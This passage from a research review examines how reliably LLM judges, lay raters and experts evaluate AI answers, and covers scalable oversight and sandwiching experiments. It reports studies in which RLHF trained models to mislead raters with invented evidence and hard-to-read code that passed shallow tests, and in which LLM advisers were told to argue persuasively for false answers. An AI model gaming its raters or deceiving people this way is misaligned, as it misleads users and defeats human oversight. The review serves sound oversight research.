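No lawyers graded the German opinions. As a partial check, Al Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 of them. Its rankings were similar to the panel's, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the two diverged on the opinions the panel scored more highly. The panel seemed more lenient than Claude about invented provisions and reversed conclusions. Invented provisions were also among the errors that GPT-4o failed to penalize in the Polish exam.

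Al Zubaer and colleagues cite other German studies of exam marking. On BenGER, a set of exam-style cases, an LLM judge reached a kappa of 0.60 with a pool of human markers. In other research, many people marked the same law-exam answers from 0 to 18, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap overstates the typical difference between two markers, because the extremes move further apart as more people mark an answer. Still, it means that a judge's disagreement with a single lawyer is poor evidence of a mistake.

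### Which law applies

A legal statement is correct only for a particular place and time, and its force depends on the rank of its source. An answer can therefore quote a real provision accurately and still rely on the wrong law.

Several bodies of law can govern a case even within one country. The 81 German reference solutions cite legal provisions 4,202 times. Of these references, 49% are to federal law, 39% to state law and about 2% to European Union law; Al Zubaer and colleagues could not classify the rest. A judge that did not know which state's law applied might approve an opinion that relied on the wrong state's statute, because that opinion could be as well written and well argued as a correct one.

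Reference answers can also become outdated. Chlapanis and colleagues warn that theirs apply the law of the year in which each exam took place, and are no longer valid if that law has since changed. An LLM judge that relied on an outdated reference answer could reject a response that correctly applied the new law.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found this problem in South Korean fire-safety law. A 2022 reform split the national fire safety code into two new codes, but commercial search engines often still rank pages with the old code highest, and models trained on earlier text often state its obsolete standards. An overseer who checks such an answer with a quick search may find a page that confirms the mistake.

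The rank of a source matters because one rule often leaves the details to another. In Korean fire-safety law, an act sets out general principles, and the enforcement decree, enforcement rule and technical standards below it supply details such as numerical limits. A question may therefore share few words with the rule that answers it.

In one question that Chae and colleagues collected from a public petition website, someone asked how to measure the area of a floor with an open-air corridor. The area helps determine whether the floor counts as "windowless" and so needs extra fire equipment. The fire-safety decree classifies a floor as windowless if its qualifying openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of its area, but it takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act, which measures from the centrelines of the walls. An overseer with only the fire-safety decree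 would have no basis for rejecting an answer that measured from the inner surface of the walls.

To test whether models notice such a gap, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, and after filtering kept 3,395 that require both. GPT-4o answered 85% correctly with both provisions. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered, and GPT-4o chose this 72% of the time. Four open-weight models scored 79% to 86% with both provisions, but chose correctly only 43% to 54% of the time when the second was withheld. Further training on legal texts made two of these models more accurate with both provisions, but less likely to recognise that one was missing. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge with the same weakness would approve a confident answer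 without the provision needed to check it.

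## LLM judges compared with chemists

Chemists can settle many disputes by experiment or calculation. For example, they can run a synthesis to see whether it produces the intended compound, or recalculate a yield from the quantities used. An LLM judge that only reads an answer has to rely on its own knowledge of chemistry, unless someone gives it a source or a program to check the answer against.

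### A flawed synthesis that read well

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including literature search and programs that predict reactions. To find out whether the tools helped, the researchers gave 14 tasks to both ChemCrow and plain GPT-4, which they told to act as an expert chemist. Some tasks were to work out how to make a compound, and others were to propose a new molecule or explain a reaction.

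Four expert chemists scored the answers on correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded the answers, acting as a teacher marking students' work. The chemists rated ChemCrow higher on all three criteria, with plain GPT-4 doing better only on easier tasks, such as making paracetamol, which it could answer from memory. The GPT-4 judge instead rated plain GPT-4 higher on average.

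The supplement to the 2024 journal version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes a task on which the LLM judge and the chemists disagreed, making a known catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step, and a laboratory robot made the catalyst from its instructions. GPT-4 proposed a long route with unnecessary steps that did not lead to the catalyst. The judge still gave GPT-4 the higher grade, writing that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

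To find the fault, a reader had to work out the structure behind each chemical name and check whether the described reaction could produce it. GPT-4's names often did not match its reactions. The researchers had used a program to turn the names into drawings for the chemists, while the judge received text. GPT-4 could also misread chemical notation. When the researchers ran ChemCrow five times on another task, its tools found the right products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 said a product's side chain had a double bond when it had only single bonds. A judge that can't reliably follow the structures can still see that an answer is orderly, confident and apparently complete.

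Bran, Cox and colleagues concluded that a model that does not understand a question well enough to answer it cannot grade the answers either. This fits the later finance results from Krumdick and colleagues, but ChemCrow's evaluation does not isolate the cause of the judge's disagreement with the chemists. The judge was the same model as one of the contestants, and models often favour their own answers. The researchers also told it to assess only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the thinking was sound, while the chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry separately. The chemists' preference for ChemCrow probably did not come from recognising its answers, since the researchers shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's to hide its style.

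GPT-4 is long outdated as a judge, but fluent explanations are still poor evidence of chemical knowledge. In their review of the field, *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) require a model to produce plausible reaction mechanisms, or distinguish them from implausible ones, in a controlled test. They do not accept fluent explanations as proof that the model understands how a reaction works.

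### Records checked against their papers

LLM judges have done much better when they could read the source. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) used one model to collect experiments from papers on the chemical recycling of PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. Each record listed details such as the catalyst, temperature, quantities and yield. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then read the whole paper, checked the record field by field and proposed corrections, citing the relevant passages.

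A typical mistake was to combine values from different experiments in the same paper. The resulting record can look chemically plausible, so even an expert might miss the mistake without the paper. Finding it with the paper in hand mostly takes careful reading and some arithmetic. The judge didn't need to be the stronger model, since gpt-oss-120b had been worse at extracting the data than the model it was checking.

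People reviewed 112 of the records and agreed with the judge on 96, or 85.7%. This probably understates the judge's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included every record on which the judge disagreed with a simpler program that compared records with a hand-made table. The judge was right on 43 of these 51 disputed records and on all 49 sampled records that both had accepted, but 8 of the 12 records that both had flagged were false alarms. If the judge was also right on all the accepted records that nobody reviewed, it was right on about 95% of the full test set of 296.

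The reviewers also examined 120 of the judge's proposed corrections. They found that 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable way of reporting a value with another, and 4 were wrong. Bin Javaid and colleagues therefore published the corrections as suggestions alongside the original data. The judge only checks existing records, so it cannot detect an experiment that the first model left out. It also cannot verify that the paper itself is right.

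Supplying facts helps less when an answer goes beyond them. Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, had models write worked solutions to train smaller models. Because leading models often lack polymer-specific knowledge, the researchers gave them each polymer's structure and known properties, and the correct answer where there was one. GPT-5 then fact-checked a sample of the solutions and was about 80% accurate at identifying correct reasoning. Most of the errors people found in the solutions were minor, such as imprecise terms or missing steps.

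GPT-5 could have caught few errors and still reached 80% accuracy, since approving everything would score as well if four fifths of the solutions were sound. A worked solution must also explain why a structure leads to a property, and a list of structures and properties is not enough to check whether the explanation is right. Mohanty and colleagues kept all the solutions and labeled each with its verdict.

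### Scoring routes and experimental plans

Some features of a chemical plan are visible in the plan itself, such as whether a synthesis forms a particular ring early. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) had conventional software propose routes to a target molecule and an LLM score how well each route fitted a request for such features. A program could also check for these features, so the researchers compared the LLM's scores with those from scripts written for the purpose.

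Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, while the scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, were no better than random even on short routes. Long routes were difficult for every model. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much success picking out suitable routes, and it was still far from perfect. The models tended to discuss reactions in groups, which made them miss details, or to lose track of where a reaction came in the sequence.

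The system was later published in the journal *Matter* as Synthegy. *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* (2026), an announcement from the team's university, EPFL, reports a double-blind study in which 36 chemists made 368 evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. How good this is depends on how often chemists agree with each other about such routes; the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed only 75% of the time. Even when chemists and the system agree that a route follows the requested strategy, it may not work in a laboratory.

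A simulation can also supply the outcome. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) simulated 200 catalytic reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. Ten models acted as the experimenter. In each of five rounds, a model chose the starting concentrations and then saw how well each mechanism fitted the results so far. It succeeded if the true mechanism fitted best at the end.

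GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored several steps of the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2. In one case, two models had narrowed the possibilities to the same four mechanisms. The first proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which should stall one mechanism but not two of the others, and it received full marks. The second proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it was trying to test, and it gave only vague predictions. It received 1 for the experiment's design and 1 for the predictions.

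Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 pieces of reasoning about predictions and experimental design without seeing the LLM judges' scores. For predictions, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and each chemist's was 0.86 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two chemists. For experimental design, it was 0.82 with one chemist and 0.58 with the other, and the second figure is so uncertain that the true correlation could be zero. These correlations compare average scores for the ten models, and each of the chemists' averages covers six pieces of reasoning. The judges and chemists therefore ranked the models similarly on predictions, but they may have disagreed about individual pieces of reasoning.

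The judges' agreement with chemists was also an imperfect guide to how closely their scores tracked success. Across the ten models, the judges' scores for experimental design had a correlation of 0.92 with success at finding the mechanism. The correlation was 0.74 for their scores on predictions, although the chemists had agreed with them more closely there. Ten models are too few to be sure that the difference between these correlations is real.

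When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to work through each reasoning step explicitly, the judges gave all nine higher average scores for their predictions. The models' success rates changed by between -5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges read the proposal but never saw how informative the experiment turned out to be. Training a model on their scores could therefore make its predictions sound sharper without improving its experiments.

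### One wrong value in a laboratory report

An LLM judge can often recalculate the results in a laboratory report from the reported quantities, but it may not do so unless prompted. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) tested this with a verified report of a student experiment that makes adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Lavinda made five altered versions, each with one intended error, and submitted all six reports to the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026.

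In the first message, the model was asked for the yield and a brief evaluation. In the second, it was told that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong, but not what. By the time it was asked for a line-by-line check in the third, it had already found every planted error.

| Planted error | Found after the first message | Found after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Product mass too high, giving a yield of 121% | Yes | Yes |
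| Melting point about 18 °C too low for a product described as pure | Yes | Yes |
| Infrared signal attributed to the wrong chemical bond | Yes | Yes |
| Far too little of one reagent to make the reported product | No | Yes |
| Starting material given in litres instead of millilitres | No | Yes |

The errors the model found immediately either gave an impossible yield or contradicted a standard reference value. Finding the other two required checking whether the quantities made sense together or suited a teaching laboratory. The model evidently had the necessary chemical knowledge, since it found both errors after a hint that contained no chemical information. Judges in the Tampered ML study also did better when told that a flaw existed.

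A simple program would have caught the reagent shortage, because the reported product was about 2.7 times the maximum the reagent could yield. It might not have caught the wrong unit. The model used the 2.75 litres as written, concluded that the other reagent limited the reaction, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%, and then praised the product's purity. After the hint, it identified the unit error but kept the 51.2% yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. An overseer who only asked whether the model had found the unit error would have missed the wrong yield.

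The hint also had a drawback. The model began all six of its second replies by acknowledging that the teaching assistant might be right, even when the report was correct. It kept the right yield for that report but raised speculative doubts. Telling a judge that something is wrong may help it find real errors but also produce false alarms, although the hint also gave the model a second chance to look.

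These results come from one run of each case on a single model, which the website did not identify. Lavinda graded the replies alone and knew which reports contained errors. Some of the altered reports differed from the original in more than one detail. The experiment shows how a judge can fail but cannot show how often current models do.

### Exam questions that reviewers had little time to check

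Human reviewers can fail in similar ways when they lack time or the right expertise. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, reported that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI agent to search the literature, and human specialists checked a sample of the questions. Ansari and colleagues later audited the exam's physics questions.

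One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, but theory predicts that it would be solid at room temperature and unusually reactive. A specialist would probably object to this answer, though someone who knows only the periodic table might accept it.

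The exam's selection process made such faults more common. It accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is mistaken. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, models fail all of those, and they solve 70% of the sound questions. Of every 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty questions and 285 sound ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 15%. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 34%, so careful review becomes more important as models improve.

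The review was not designed to catch all these faults. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes, which is rarely enough time to search the literature on a specialised point. The exam's organisers later did their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. This is lower than FutureHouse's figure, but the two checks used different methods and different sets of questions.

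## People without expertise as raters

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how clear it is, what its author seems to intend, or how much the rater already trusts its source. This often works well enough in everyday life, but a wrong answer can be clear, well meant and from a trusted source.

### Generous marks for good intentions

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had experts, crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) and LLM judges rate the same 200 text conversations, in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to offer support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating scheme, for a total of 21 questions. One question was how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

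The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts larger disagreements on a scale as worse than smaller ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts. Median agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.60 for the LLM judge Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowd workers. (The discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowd workers, but the study's detailed results support 0.33.) The crowd workers did worse than the experts even though they were compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert.

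The crowd workers mostly erred in one direction, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others marked it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

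Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions, while the rating schemes are based on what the message does. They did not test this, and the crowd workers may also have made less effort. An hour of training did not bring crowd workers up to the experts' level. Trained crowd workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.51 on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not remove the difference either, since an average keeps any bias the raters share.

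The LLM judge, Gemini, agreed little with the experts on whether the supporter had dismissed the person's emotions. Its kappa with them was 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the crowd workers and 0.35 to 0.51 between experts.

### What lay people think to check

Crowd workers in the empathy study were given the experts' questions, but Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write their own criteria for judging chatbot replies. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The lay users were five people who had received professional advice on nutrition and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant wrote criteria for three requests, then read three replies to each request and revised the criteria.

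For a request about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the reply to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A reply could meet the lay user's criterion and still recommend a cereal with far too much sugar.

The table shows the average number of criteria on some of the subjects where the groups differed most.

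| Subject of the criteria | Experts, before reading replies | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematical concepts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematical language | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual format (nutrition) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Visual format (mathematics) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

After seeing some replies, experts began asking for good formatting, but lay users did not begin asking about diet safety. When a reply on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude both. A lay user in the nutrition group asked for more explanation of which diets help with losing weight and which with building muscle. Both people noticed something missing, but only the dietitian's criterion would have caught the questionable advice.

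Each group had only five people, so the exact averages mean little. The participants were also writing criteria rather than judging replies, so a lay user who didn't think to write a safety criterion might still object to an obviously dangerous diet. Some of the gap might close if experts wrote the criteria and other people applied them. HealthBench divides the work in a similar way, with physicians writing the criteria and LLMs applying them.

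### Accurate and inaccurate medical advice

Much wrong medical advice sounds reasonable. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. A language model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical knowledge could easily think the model's answer was the more careful one.

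Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. An answer counted as low when most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so some of the low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

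In the first experiment, 98 members of the public each read ten questions, with an answer to each from either a doctor or the model, and guessed who had written each answer. They guessed correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the model's accurate answers and 50% of its inaccurate ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, participants rated answers without knowing the source. They judged the model's accurate answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about as good as the doctors', or better. They also said they were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

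The doctors' low ratings were probably due in part to their writing. Some of their answers were abrupt and full of typing errors, and participants in the first experiment found the model's answers easier to understand. This helps explain the problem, because it means that readers took clarity as a sign that an answer was sound.

### An adviser that is always wrong

People might learn to distrust a source if it misled them often enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards.

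The adviser was usually an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
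|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, LLM adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, all psychology students. The last conversation was about a question they had been unsure about, which made them easy to persuade. Participants who received feedback after each conversation relied less on an adviser that had been wrong every time, though 61% still followed it. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. In the first experiment, participants answered 51% of the final questions correctly before the conversation and 47% after it, so the adviser had not helped them overall.

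The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the adviser. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The percentages are the shares of people who gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. The difference between the two figures without feedback, 38% and 48%, could be due to chance.

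With feedback, participants whose adviser had always been wrong were persuaded 21% of the time, while those whose adviser had always been right were persuaded 67% of the time. Participants learned from feedback how reliable their adviser had been, but not how to recognise a bad argument. When a previously reliable adviser made a mistake, most participants accepted it. An overseer could likewise accept the mistakes of a system that is usually right.

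The one-line hints, which named an answer without giving reasons, persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, although a hint is as accurate as a conversation that argues for the same answer. Much of the adviser's influence therefore came from its arguments, even when it argued for something false.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A good record made participants more likely to accept GPT-5's answers but made little difference for human advisers, perhaps because people who did not understand an answer explained it badly even when it was right. Trust in GPT-5 was high from the first conversation, so it had little room to rise, but it fell when participants saw mistakes.

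Participants had some ability to tell true answers from false ones. In the first conversation of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 88% of the time if it was true and 54% if it was false. But they did not conclude from the arguments they rejected that the adviser was unreliable, and in the last conversation they trusted it no less than before.

This sensitivity also depended on confidence. Across the four experiments, LLM advisers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if the participant was 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive if the participant was 50% confident and so had the least idea of the answer. High confidence did not reliably indicate knowledge, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

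Advisers were more successful in conversations that began with flattery, but the researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

The advisers were probably more persuasive than ordinary assistants, because the researchers had told them to deceive people if necessary and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. But in the first experiment, the researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, which is roughly the warning that chatbot users get.

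### Why a lack of expertise is also a lack of feedback

The feedback in these experiments was prompt, clear and certainly correct. Jones and colleagues point out that real users rarely get such feedback. People usually ask about things they do not know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a bad cover letter. Some questions about history or politics are never settled.

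Experts who judge a model's work also learn how reliable the model is. After reading twenty of its meal plans, a dietitian knows roughly how often the model makes mistakes and for which kinds of patient. A client who reads the same plans may learn only that they are all well written. The client is less able to judge any single plan and also has no record of the model's past accuracy, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. Web access or a second model arguing the other side could supply some of the missing feedback, if the client can tell which source to believe.

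In the third experiment, participants who had received feedback and those who had not had equally little expertise and the same kind of adviser, but only those with feedback adjusted their trust. Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise gave more accurate answers at first but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so these results are weak evidence about real experts. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted persuasion somewhat better.

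### How raters' mistakes enter training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a model's answers, then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgments are the only measure in this process of whether the answers are right.

Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and raters approve a share $t$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. The share of all answers they approve is

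$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right ($a = 0.5$), and raters approve 80% of the right answers ($t = 0.8$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). Raters then approve 60% of all answers. The model can raise this to 70% by being right 75% of the time, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and on subjects where the model cannot easily learn the truth, the second may be easier.

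*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models that are now obsolete. One answered two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

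For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the human raters they had observed, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 raters for the stories had the text and three minutes per question. The ten raters for the programs were students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it.

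| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. Raters became much more likely to accept a wrong answer, even though they spent as much time on the answers as before, or slightly more. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, raters accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version from before training was clearly laid out and passed 58.3%, but it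 failed the first test a rater tried.

These raters mainly lacked time, not training. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters with different levels of skill, so their study shows what can happen when a model is trained using shallow checks, but not how much of the damage more skilled raters would prevent.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given any of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

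Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original study had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model's accuracy remained close to chance. They tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human raters. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if those cuts explained most of the effect there.

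In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique, the original team argued that many companies also cut long texts in training. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some human rating, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

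The experiment is best read as an extreme case. When the verdicts used in training contain almost no information about correctness, a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and people with the text in front of them will accept more of its mistakes. The same kind of training can improve accuracy considerably if the verdicts do contain that information. Ordinary training falls between these two cases, and is probably closer to the first on subjects the raters do not know.

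*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect after RLHF. More than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace-based test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This comparison measured the model's language, not how many people it would have deceived.

### Clarity, tone and usefulness

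Lay raters may still judge well enough, or even better than experts, whether an answer is clear, friendly and useful to people like themselves. Szymanski and colleagues found, for example, that lay users thought of headings, plain language and cost before reading any replies, while experts added criteria about layout only after seeing examples. The researchers recommend that experts write criteria for the content and lay users contribute criteria for ease of use.

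Crowd workers also did well on one question in the empathy study, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. Their weighted kappa with the experts was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for Gemini. For six questions from another dataset, the people who had sought support rated the replies themselves. Crowd workers agreed with these ratings more closely than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion should count for more than a theory of empathy. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowd workers and support seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

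Lay raters can reliably report whether they understood an answer and liked its tone. Usefulness is harder for them to judge because it depends on correctness. Readers in Shekar and colleagues' study found inaccurate medical advice complete and satisfactory, but advice that leads someone to the wrong treatment is not useful. Many systems for collecting preferences ask raters only which answer is better, which combines their judgements of clarity and tone with a judgement of the content that they may be unable to make.

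## Sandwiching experiments

Sandwiching experiments test whether people who cannot judge a model's answers unaided can do so with the model's help, for example by questioning it about its reasons. The experiments use subjects where experts can later determine whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). "Scalable oversight" is the field's name for methods that should keep working as models become more capable than the people who supervise them.

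### Cotra's proposal

The design places the model between two groups of people, non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack the knowledge to do it or check it, while the experts have that knowledge. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by training it, questioning it or using any other method, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts assess the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it.

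Bowman and colleagues describe Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also outdated studies and uninformed social media posts, so it may be able to give the right advice and still not do so. In the experiment, people without medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. For example, they might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and for the same reasons. Clinicians would then judge how well this worked.

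The experts stay out until the end because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody knows more than the model. A method that trained the model on clinicians' answers might work well for medical advice, but it would be useless where no such answers exist. The non-experts must also decide for themselves when the model is good enough. If the experts find that the non-experts stopped too early, researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, so that overseers could eventually use it without experts to check them.

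### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, small and weak by current standards.

One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories roughly 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story, while the model received the full text. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. They could not search the web, but they could ask the model anything and restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

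| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. They still scored well below the expert figures, though these are only rough guides. The MMLU figure is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had time to read the story.

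Participants learned to trust the model on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and searched the story for them, which is much quicker than reading the whole story. MMLU questions came with no text to check against, and participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible claims that were false.

The model's help also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. Their accuracy rose less, from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Pooling the four participants' answers made the overconfidence much worse. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Part of this overconfidence comes from the pooling method, which multiplies the participants' probabilities as if they had reached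 their views independently, although all four had consulted the same model. An overseer who sent an expert only the answers below 99% would have missed about 16 of the 22 errors.

Two other design choices probably made the method look better than it was. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each task, who had scored 84% or 89% without help. These participants had no knowledge gap for the model to fill, but excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

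### Oversight or a division of labour?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that some of the gain on MMLU could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's otherwise. People could therefore have improved without detecting the model's mistakes.

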